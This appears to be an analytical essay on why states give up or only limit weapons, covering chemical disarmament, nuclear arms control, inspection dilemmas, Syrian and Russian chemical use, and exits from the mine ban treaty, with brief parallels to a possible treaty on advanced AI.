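Bush gave up the reserve in May 1991, announcing that once the CWC was in force, the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation, and would destroy its whole stock. Iraq had plenty of gas but had not used it against the American-led coalition in the Gulf War, which had ended about ten weeks earlier. James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that he had deliberately let Iraq believe a chemical attack might bring a nuclear reply, although Bush had already decided against one. The bluff may have deterred Saddam Hussein, but he also had reason to fear that the coalition would march on Baghdad,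 and its troops had masks and protective suits.

After the Gulf War, American defense leaders saw conventional forces as able to replace chemical weapons in most of their deterrent role, with nuclear weapons still available as a threat. In 1994 General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators considering the Chemical Weapons Convention that the war had shown retaliation in kind was not needed to deter a gas attack. He said the armed forces would rely on chemical defences and overwhelming force. In 1996 William Perry, the secretary of defense, told senators that the United States could make a devastating response without nuclear weapons, but he would not rule them out.

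Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its declared stock. The United States destroyed its last chemical munition in July 2023, completing the destruction of all stockpiles declared under the treaty, more than 72,000 tonnes. Some states may have declared less than they had. The Carnegie Council accuses Russia of lying about its stocks, citing the 2018 poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Soviet-designed nerve agent. But an assassination takes far less nerve agent than a war, and Devereaux saw no sign that Russia was preparing to use gas in battle.

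### The poor man's atomic bomb

The substitution argument also implies that states without nuclear weapons should find gas harder to give up. This idea is often called "the poor man's atomic bomb", and Rafsanjani used a similar phrase in Iran in 1988. Egypt has refused to sign the CWC and cites Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal as the reason. Syria stayed out until 2013 and, according to the Carnegie Council, saw its chemical weapons as a necessary deterrent against Israel.

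Egypt and Syria also used gas in conflicts that did not involve Israel. Egypt used it from 1963 to 1967 against royalist forces in Yemen, who had no nuclear weapons, and Syria used it against its own people. Egypt's position also helps it put pressure on Israel in bargaining, whether or not Egypt has any gas it wants to keep. The link to Israel is probably part of the reason for both countries' policies, but official statements alone cannot show how large a part.

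Gas is a very weak replacement for a nuclear weapon. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) quotes a 1968 report by the UN secretary-general that put the destructive power of nuclear weapons "several orders of magnitude greater" than that of gas. In 1995 a Japanese cult released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, where conditions were close to ideal for an attacker. The attack killed 12 people and injured about a thousand. Gas could still deter an enemy who feared for unprotected civilians, but a state that relied on it would have a much weaker deterrent than a nuclear power has.

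Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, estimated how likely countries were, in a given year between 1945 and 2000, to start pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons if they had not already done so. Countries tended to pursue these weapons together. After controls for wealth, alliances, treaty membership and other factors, a country already pursuing chemical weapons was about 13 times as likely to start pursuing nuclear ones. A country pursuing nuclear weapons was almost five times as likely to start a chemical programme. But for countries that already had nuclear weapons, the estimated chance of starting a chemical programme was close to zero. Horowitz and Narang concluded that nuclear states lose interest in chemical and biological weapons and sometimes give them up.

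Poor Toulabi repeated the analysis and found a simpler explanation for the last result. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every nuclear state already had chemical weapons when it acquired nuclear ones, and most kept them long afterwards. These states could not start pursuing weapons they already had, so they had dropped out of the comparison. With Poor Toulabi's new data on chemical and biological programmes, nuclear states appeared more likely to seek chemical weapons, though the effect was not statistically significant.

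This criticism removes the main statistical support for substitution. It leaves open whether nuclear weapons influence disarmament, because the test measured when states start programmes, not when they scrap arsenals. Nuclear states mostly kept their chemical weapons, which is a bigger problem for the substitution argument than either set of estimates.

### States that gave up gas without nuclear weapons

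Most members of the CWC have no nuclear weapons. Many of them never had chemical weapons either, so they gave up little by joining, and their membership is weak evidence about whether nuclear weapons replaced chemical ones. The more useful cases are the states that gave up chemical weapons without having nuclear weapons. Eight members declared stockpiles under the treaty. Of these, the United States, Russia and India had nuclear weapons, while Albania, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria did not.

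South Korea partly fits the argument, because the United States has nuclear weapons and has promised to defend it. NATO had a similar arrangement. In the mid-1970s the American review group noted that none of the allies, except possibly France, had an offensive chemical capability, and it considered supplying them from American stocks. A state can thus rely on an ally's weapons as a substitute for its own chemical arsenal.

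In 2003 Libya agreed to dismantle its chemical weapons and its nuclear programme together, in exchange for an end to sanctions and normal relations with the West, so it did not keep a nuclear substitute for gas. Syria joined the CWC while the United States was threatening air strikes, and then continued to use gas. Iraq had lost a war and had inspectors on its territory when it gave up its chemical weapons. Rewards and coercion can lead a state to renounce chemical weapons without a substitute, although Syria's conduct suggests that a government under pressure may keep what it still finds useful.

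### Precision weapons as the better substitute

Devereaux sums up the Cold War search for a use for gas on ACOUP: "Either conventional weapons get the job done, or you escalate to nuclear systems." He attributes gas's lack of a role mainly to precision-guided weapons and the fast manoeuvre of modern armies, more than to nuclear weapons.

Guided conventional weapons explain the American decisions better than nuclear weapons do. A guided bomb can destroy a headquarters or an aircraft shelter, which gas cannot, and commanders can use it without risking nuclear war. The timing also fits, since the United States kept the option of chemical retaliation for more than four decades after it acquired nuclear weapons, but gave it up within months of seeing what its guided weapons could do in Iraq.

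The timing is not conclusive, because the Cold War was ending in the same years. In 1969 the National Security Council staff had named the Soviet Union as the only chemical threat to the United States, so the main reason for keeping gas was disappearing as precision weapons arrived. Precision weapons also explain Russia's decision less well, because Russia had far fewer of them in the 1990s and relied more on its nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons may have been the more important substitute there.

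The strongest powers also wanted weaker states to give up their chemical weapons. Meselson, in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, argued that American policy could have an important and possibly decisive effect on whether other countries refrained from chemical and biological warfare. Giving up these weapons is a worse trade for the weaker states, which helps explain why Egypt has stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

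A state can give up a weapon more easily, then, when it has a better way to do the same job. The United States kept its chemical weapons long after it had nuclear ones, which shows that having a more powerful weapon is not enough. The replacement has to work in the situations where the state would have used the old weapon, and the state has to be willing to accept its expense and other drawbacks. States have found no such replacement for nuclear weapons, which they have limited but not given up.

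A substitute for advanced AI would have to deliver enough of the expected gains that the rest no longer seemed worth the risk, even to a government that suspected its rivals of cheating. Nuclear weapons might deter an attack by a rival that had advanced AI, provided the rival's AI could not disable them, but they would not cure diseases or make an economy grow. Human experts and existing AI can do some of the same work as advanced AI, and narrow systems built for particular tasks might do more. But governments want advanced AI largely because they expect it to outperform these alternatives across most kinds of work.

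## Why have nuclear weapons been limited but not given up?

The strongest armies had substitutes for chemical weapons, but they have found none for nuclear weapons. Nuclear arms control therefore shows what states do when a proposed ban covers something they value highly. States have agreed to caps, inspections and large cuts, and most countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. But nine states have them, and none has agreed to give them up.

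The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 it had fallen to an estimated 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. About 9,745 of these warheads were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert.

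| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

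The total number of nuclear warheads fell by 54 during 2025 because Russia and the United States dismantled old ones. But the number in military stockpiles rose by 131, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising too.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to abolish nuclear weapons came when only the United States had them. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. It would send inspectors into every country, and no state could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

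The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban the bomb and require existing bombs to be destroyed within three months, with controls to be arranged afterward. His government also insisted on keeping its veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan went no further, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

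Each proposal would have left the other side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to halt its bomb project and admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. If the arrangement broke down, only the Americans would have known how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and probably intended to get one whatever the commission decided.

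### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep them for the time being. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

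Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten states that have not committed by treaty to forgo nuclear weapons. Five of them are the recognised nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine nuclear powers is a much better result than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned that there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s.

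The NPT is good evidence that states will sometimes renounce weapons that are useful to them. However, many members could not have built a bomb anyway, and others had a substitute. West Germany and Japan had the necessary industry, but the United States had promised to defend them, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. For a state without such an ally, the main benefit was that its neighbours also promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors checked that they kept the promise.

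The inspections have not always worked. Baker writes that the original system concentrated on the sites states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections, which led governments to strengthen them considerably. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. The IAEA then inspected and found that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency can only report a violation, and the Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions or authorise force.

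The five nuclear powers have not disarmed, and the other members increasingly resent it. In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement, as the previous two had. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the negotiators had already weakened the text several times, even removing a direct call on the United States and Russia to start talks on new limits.

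### Limits on the American and Soviet arsenals

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history from the American Foreign Service Association, calls the crisis the first impetus for real nuclear arms control, because it shook both countries' leaders. The two governments agreed on a partial test ban in 1963 and on the first limits on their arsenals in 1972.

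One of the 1972 agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. Effective defences might have let one side attack without fear of retaliation, so limiting them protected the deterrent value of both countries' weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate about weapons: to disarm, to make war less likely by stabilising the balance, and to gain an advantage over the rival. It argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) adds that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Seeking advantage or dominance would not lead a government to give up its own nuclear weapons.

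The treaties became more ambitious as relations improved. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both could still reach the same targets with other missiles and aircraft, so these missiles added little military value. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994, reduced the long-range arsenals. Under it, inspectors could visit sites at short notice and were stationed permanently at some missile plants. A second START treaty never took effect. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) came into force in 2003, and New START replaced it in 2011.

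### The end of New START

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but did not limit warheads in storage. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, although both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits.

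The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that President Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused. For the first time since 1972, no agreement limits the two largest arsenals.

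Both countries can now deploy more weapons quickly by taking warheads out of storage. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* reports that the US Air Force said it was ready, if ordered, to load extra warheads onto its 400 Minuteman missiles, which carry one each. It could also return 30 B-52 bombers to nuclear duty. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) says the US Navy has already begun putting more missiles on some submarines, but Il Giornale describes this only as a possibility.

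In late February, American officials met Russian and then Chinese representatives in Geneva. According to a Reuters report relayed by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026), the United States wanted China in a treaty, China's ambassador ruled this out, and Russia wanted the British and French arsenals to count too. All five countries' arsenals are likely to grow. SIPRI writes that China, which is expanding fastest, may have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would still be only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. In March, President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal, and Britain plans to enlarge its own.

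On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, China. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". However, their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). One hopeful sign was that President Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. The American advocacy group's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" and said that no negotiations had begun.

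Both sides may still have valued limits when the treaty ended. Russia offered to keep them, and for three years both countries said they were observing them, though there were no inspections. But the limits covered only Russia and the United States, and the United States now worries about a third country. Limits that suit two equal rivals become less attractive to both when another power is catching up, and that power has little reason to accept a cap that would keep it far behind.

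### The nuclear ban treaty

States without nuclear weapons have adopted a ban like the one on chemical weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, forbids members to develop, test, make, hold, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together more than half the world's countries (UN News, republished by allAfrica, 2026), but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

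Supporters of the ban treaty argue that deterrence will fail sooner or later. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African diplomat who presided over the treaty's first review conference in November 2026, said that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons forever without ever using them, even by accident, "defies credibility". Supporters also hope that the treaty will stigmatise nuclear weapons, as earlier agreements did with gas. It is too early to rule this out, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 72 years after the Geneva Protocol was signed. But major powers that had used gas, including Britain, France and Germany, joined the Protocol within a few years, while no nuclear power has so far joined the ban treaty.

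### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s under its white minority government. F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled after he became president in 1989. The country joined the NPT in 1991, and he disclosed the programme in 1993. In Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026), Foreign Minister Ronald Lamola calls South Africa the only country to have developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them. He says humanitarian concerns have guided its nuclear policy since then.

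The decision itself had other causes. South Africa had feared Soviet-backed forces in the region, especially the Cuban troops in Angola. By 1989 those troops were leaving and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had little purpose. They also hindered better relations with the West. Many observers suspect that the government also did not want a future black-majority government to inherit them.

Ukraine inherited its nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. About 1,900 long-range warheads remained on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and a lot of money to turn the warheads into a deterrent of its own. In 1994 it agreed to send them all to Russia. In exchange it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain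 that they would respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996.

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons to deter Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nobody can know whether a Ukrainian arsenal would have prevented these attacks, or whether Ukraine could have kept one despite American and Russian pressure. Other governments may still conclude that written assurances are a poor substitute for a deterrent.

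South Africa and Ukraine could give up their nuclear weapons because the weapons were worth unusually little to their governments and because foreign powers offered something in return. Neither did so under a mutual ban. South Africa had no nuclear rival in the region, and Ukraine handed its warheads to Russia, the state it had most reason to fear. These cases show that a government can give up nuclear weapons, but not that rivals who both value them can do so together.

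### Why deterrence favours limits over a ban

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nuclear weapons are valuable mainly as a deterrent, because an enemy that expects a nuclear reply has a strong reason not to attack. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that some world leaders now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack by a hostile state. He thinks this increases the danger, and points out that India and Pakistan fought briefly in May 2025 although both have nuclear weapons. Even so, gas never offered a comparable guarantee against an army with masks and suits, and there is no protection as cheap as these against a nuclear explosion.

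A state needs only a limited number of nuclear weapons to deter an attack, provided enough of them would survive a first strike. A few dozen warheads could destroy a rival's largest cities, so the first hundred matter far more than the next thousand. In an interview before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said "you only need about ten", but added that deep cuts would be hard for him. Governments can therefore save money by reducing a large arsenal without losing much of its value, but giving up the last weapons would remove nearly all of that value.

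Cheating also matters much less under a cap than under a ban. If two countries each have 1,550 deployed warheads and one hides 50 more, the balance hardly changes. Under a ban, the same 50 warheads would make the cheater the only nuclear power.

Nuclear weapons deter conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones, which makes a ban less attractive to states with weaker armies. Even if every state complied with a ban, Pakistan and North Korea would face opponents with stronger conventional forces and have no nuclear weapons to deter them.

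### What a mutual ban is worth

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a weapon's value affects a ban. Two equal rivals each decide whether to arm. If only one arms, it gains *a* and the other loses *a*. If both arm, neither gets ahead, and each loses *c*, the expense of the race plus the added danger of war.

| | Rival abstains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 0 | −*a* |
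| State arms | +*a* | −*c* |

The table gives the payoff to the first state. A mutual ban gives each side 0 and mutual arming gives it −*c*, so both prefer the ban whenever *c* is above zero, however useful the weapon is. (People who believe that nuclear weapons have prevented another world war would dispute this, since on their view mutual arming is better than a ban and *c* is negative.)

To last, a ban must also deter cheating. Suppose a cheater is caught with probability *p*, and both rivals then return to arming. Cheating has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *c*, which is greater than 0, the value of complying, if *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *c*).

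For a gas-like weapon, let *a* be 1 and *c* be 2. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 1/3. For a nuclear-like weapon, let *a* be 100 and *c* be 20, which raises that threshold to 5/6. The nuclear-like ban saves each side ten times as much as the gas-like one, but inspectors have to catch at least five cheaters in six to protect it. A weapon's high value therefore makes a ban both more useful and harder to keep, because the race it prevents is worse and the reward for breaking it is greater.

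The detection threshold depends on the size of *a* relative to *c*. If each side lost 200 instead of 20 in the nuclear-like race, the threshold would fall back to 0.33. This may be part of why the Cuban Missile Crisis helped arms control, since it showed leaders that the race was more dangerous than they had thought. The danger of losing control of an AI system would affect the threshold in a similar way.

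The example assumes that a state that catches its rival cheating will arm in response. With the nuclear-like numbers it would, because it would lose 100 by staying unarmed and only 20 by arming. With the gas-like numbers it would lose 1 by staying unarmed and 2 by arming, so its threat to arm is hard to believe unless the state can punish the cheater in some other way. A ban on a valuable weapon therefore has one advantage, which is that the victim's threat to respond is credible.

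Now suppose the rivals are unequal, and one believes it has a 70% chance of winning a nuclear-like race. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth −100 and racing itself still subtracts 20, so its expected payoff from racing is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 − 20 = +20. The ban is worth 0 to it, so it refuses, as it would at any probability of winning above 60%. With the gas-like numbers, even a state that was certain to win would accept the ban, because winning is worth 1 and racing subtracts 2.

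The weaker side might be able to win the leader's consent by offering concessions. If it agrees about the odds, it expects to lose 60 in the race, so it could offer concessions worth more than 20 and still lose less than it would by racing. But no such bargain exists if each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, since both then expect to gain from the race. A bargain can also fail because the leader doubts that the concessions will continue once it has given up its lead.

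### When inspections endanger the inspected state

In the example, the chance of detection is fixed. In practice, a state decides how much to let inspectors see, and revealing more can put it in danger. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control. They say fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory.

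The model has two states in a dispute. The first can invest in arms, at a cost of *k*, and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. Under a deal, it does not arm, and the second state offers it a better settlement in return. The second state watches for cheating. If it detects any, the deal collapses, and it can respond by arming too or going to war.

In the simplest version, the first state admits no inspectors, and the other relies on spies and satellites. These have a chance *t* of detecting an investment that has not yet succeeded. A deal is possible only if

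δ × [λ + *t*(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ δ × λ × *G* − *k*

Here *S* is the total value the deal creates compared with its collapse, which is the most the second state can offer as a reward. *G* is what the first state would gain by becoming armed instead of being caught and punished, and δ is the weight both states give to the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the cheating succeeds and becomes obvious or because it fails and is detected. The right side is the temptation to cheat. As in the payoff example, a more valuable weapon raises *G* and requires better detection, while a more costly arms race raises *S* and makes the deal easier to keep.

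If spies and satellites are not good enough, the first state can admit inspectors and raise the chance of detection. But inspectors may also learn where its forces are, how good they are and how to attack them. The other state would then do better in a war and might break the deal to exploit what it learned. In some cases, any inspections strict enough to reassure one side would be too dangerous for the other. No deal is then possible, even though both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both states can arm.

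This problem is especially serious for nuclear weapons, because their deterrent value depends on the enemy being unable to destroy them all in a first strike. A state that lets a rival inspect every possible hiding place also reveals which sites the rival would need to attack.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, they argue, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that time covered only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Scharre and Lamberth add that the signatories of the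 1922 naval treaty mainly wanted to avoid the expense of a naval race, which is the saving that *c* represents. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics or the wish for superiority. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement. That answer works when the two sides agree on who is ahead, but it is weaker when both expect to win, as the example with two confident rivals shows.

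Baker's history of nuclear inspections gives some reason for optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapons were based and let inspectors visit. They began with intermediate-range missiles and moved on to long-range ones, where more was at stake. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, including START I and New START, although undiscovered violations would not appear in this record. Inspections under these systems were also easier than verifying a ban would be, because they covered missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, which are fairly easy to find and count. No treaty between the two countries has required inspectors to account for every warhead in storage.

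## Do bans hold when a weapon becomes useful again?

If states give up weapons mainly because they have little use for them, a ban should weaken once the weapon becomes useful again. A weapon can regain its usefulness without any new invention, for example when a war of movement turns into a war of trenches. Syria, Russia, five of Russia's neighbours and the Soviet Union are test cases, because each is known or alleged to have broken a ban, or has openly left one.

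A government may also break a ban for reasons other than the weapon's usefulness. It may expect no serious punishment, in which case violations should increase when the first ones go unpunished and decrease when someone punishes them seriously. Or it may fear a neighbour that doesn't observe the ban, in which case the states closest to that neighbour should be the first to leave the ban.

### Gas against besieged towns in Syria

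Syria had built its chemical arsenal at least partly to deter Israel, and the civil war that began in 2011 gave it another use for gas. The most complete count of chemical attacks in the war comes from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) reviewed 498 reports of attacks between December 2012 and April 2018 and accepted 336 of them. They attributed about 98% of these attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group. By May 2020, GPPi (2020) had accepted 349 of 519 reports.

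About 90% of the 336 attacks came after August 2013, when a sarin attack on rebel-held suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. To avoid American air strikes, Syria joined the CWC that October and handed over its declared stockpile, which other countries finished destroying in August 2014. Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which Syria could still hold because chlorine has civilian uses such as water treatment. Chlorine is far less lethal than sarin, so a chlorine attack was less likely to make international news. Schneider and Lütkefend report that medical workers counted 188 deaths directly from chlorine and treated more than 5,000 injured people.

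The Syrian government's chemical attacks had little effect on the front lines. Most were aimed at towns that supported the rebels, and five of these towns suffered a quarter of all the attacks. The government's clearest gain from them came in April 2018 at Douma, the last town holding out in the Eastern Ghouta suburbs. *The Rationale* (Schneider and Lütkefend 2020) reports that local first responders counted more than 23,000 projectiles fired at Eastern Ghouta and only 19 chlorine attacks. Yet fear of gas was widespread, and residents demonstrated for a negotiated settlement. On 7 April a chemical attack killed at least 43 people, and the rebels agreed to surrender within hours. Rebel commanders said afterwards that they could have held off the ground offensives, but gave up because they could not protect civilians.

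Douma was also surrounded, short of food and under heavy conventional bombardment, and its rebels were already negotiating terms with Russia. So gas probably hastened a surrender that was coming anyway.

The government faced modest penalties for these attacks. The United States fired missiles at one airbase after a sarin attack in April 2017, and the United States, Britain and France struck several government sites after the Douma attack in 2018. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the international team that had been identifying those responsible. CWC members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. The 2017 missile strike didn't stop the attacks. As of January 2019 the researchers had confirmed no attacks after Douma, although government forces used chlorine again later that year. The 2018 strikes may have had some effect, but by then the government had also retaken most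 of the besieged areas and needed gas less.

Usefulness best explains why Syria started using gas, and weak enforcement explains how it could continue after signing the ban. Syria may have built its original arsenal out of fear of Israel, but that doesn't explain why it attacked Syrian towns. The ban still had some effect, since it made Syria give up most of its sarin and gave it a reason to use something less deadly.

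### Irritants and chloropicrin in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, five years after announcing that it had destroyed its chemical weapons. By the end of that year, much of the front was entrenched, and gas works best against static armies. According to Ukraine and its allies, Russian troops have regularly used irritants such as CS against Ukrainian positions, which the CWC forbids. *Russia's chemical weapons may get out of control if we do nothing*, an opinion article by Tsybulska, the head of a Ukrainian campaign group, describes the purpose as forcing soldiers out of shelter so that conventional weapons can hit them. American troops used CS against bunkers in Vietnam for much the same reason.

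In 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of also using a more dangerous chemical, chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russia was intensifying its use of chemical weapons and that its troops now commonly used both chloropicrin and irritants. The Dutch defence minister linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to these attacks and said that more than 2,500 soldiers had reported symptoms to the Ukrainian health authorities. The Dutch said they had gathered their own intelligence, but they published little of it.

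In March 2026 Ukraine's delegation told the OPCW that it had documented more than 12,500 Russian uses of munitions containing chemical substances since the invasion, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 125 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026). Two months later Ukraine's defence ministry put the figure at more than 13,300, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Міноборони України* (2026) reports. The ministry says use was mostly sporadic in 2023, rose sharply from 2024 and stayed high in the first half of 2026. Ukraine has an interest in a high count, and outsiders have examined only a small fraction of the incidents.

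The OPCW has confirmed less than Ukraine claims. Three of its missions found riot-control agents in samples Ukraine had handed over. They did not determine who had used the chemicals, and at the March meeting Ukraine asked for better ways to identify those responsible. Because the findings concern only riot-control agents, the claim that chloropicrin was used depends on Western intelligence and Ukraine's own evidence.

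In November 2026 the OPCW published, at Ukraine's request, a Ukrainian investigation that blames Russian troops for using CS, a tear gas, near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024 (Ukrinform, *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*). Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards, which is not an endorsement of the investigation's conclusion. The European Union and 35 countries welcomed the report. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed that it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

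Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026) reports Tarabrin's claim that Ukrainian forces used chloropicrin in January and April 2026. The article is from Russian state media and offers no independent evidence for the claim.

If the Western and Ukrainian accounts are right, usefulness is again the best explanation. The chemicals appear to kill few people, but they make it harder for soldiers to stay under cover, and Ukraine has no chemical arsenal for Russia to fear. Usefulness alone doesn't explain the timing, though, because the trenches were already there in 2023, when Ukraine recorded few attacks. Russian commanders may have learned that they could use irritants without serious consequences. Penalties have been limited, and Tsybulska writes that by early 2026 only 54 of the 160 companies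 that researchers had linked to the chemicals were under sanctions. Ukrainian units may also have become better at reporting attacks.

### Leaving the mine ban

Syria kept using gas after joining the CWC, and Russia is accused of breaking the same treaty. Russia's neighbours, by contrast, openly left the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, which forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. Small and middle powers and campaigning groups created the treaty, and 122 countries signed it within two days. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), even the major powers that refused to join largely avoided using such mines for years.

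In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, they said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown considerably and that they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. Finland announced the same decision in April. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a member gives notice, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

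Poland and Finland have since begun preparing to rearm:

| Country | Plan | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers | Production could begin by the end of 2026 |
| Finland | One million mines, at a cost of about €100 million | No contract signed by October; production planned from 2028 |

The figure for Poland comes from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual *Landmine Monitor*, as reported in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The figures for Finland come from Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. Finland's order is about as large as its stock before it joined the treaty in 2012, according to European Pravda's *Фінляндія планує угоду щодо закупівлі мільйона протипіхотних мін* (2026). Lithuania said it would open talks on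 buying or making mines.

Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, calls mines one of the most important parts of his country's border defences. But in The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, he says that Poland will keep them in storage unless there is a realistic threat of attack. Prime Minister Donald Tusk wants to be able to mine the border within 48 hours. Anti-tank mines were always legal, so these governments must think that anti-personnel mines add something that anti-tank mines do not.

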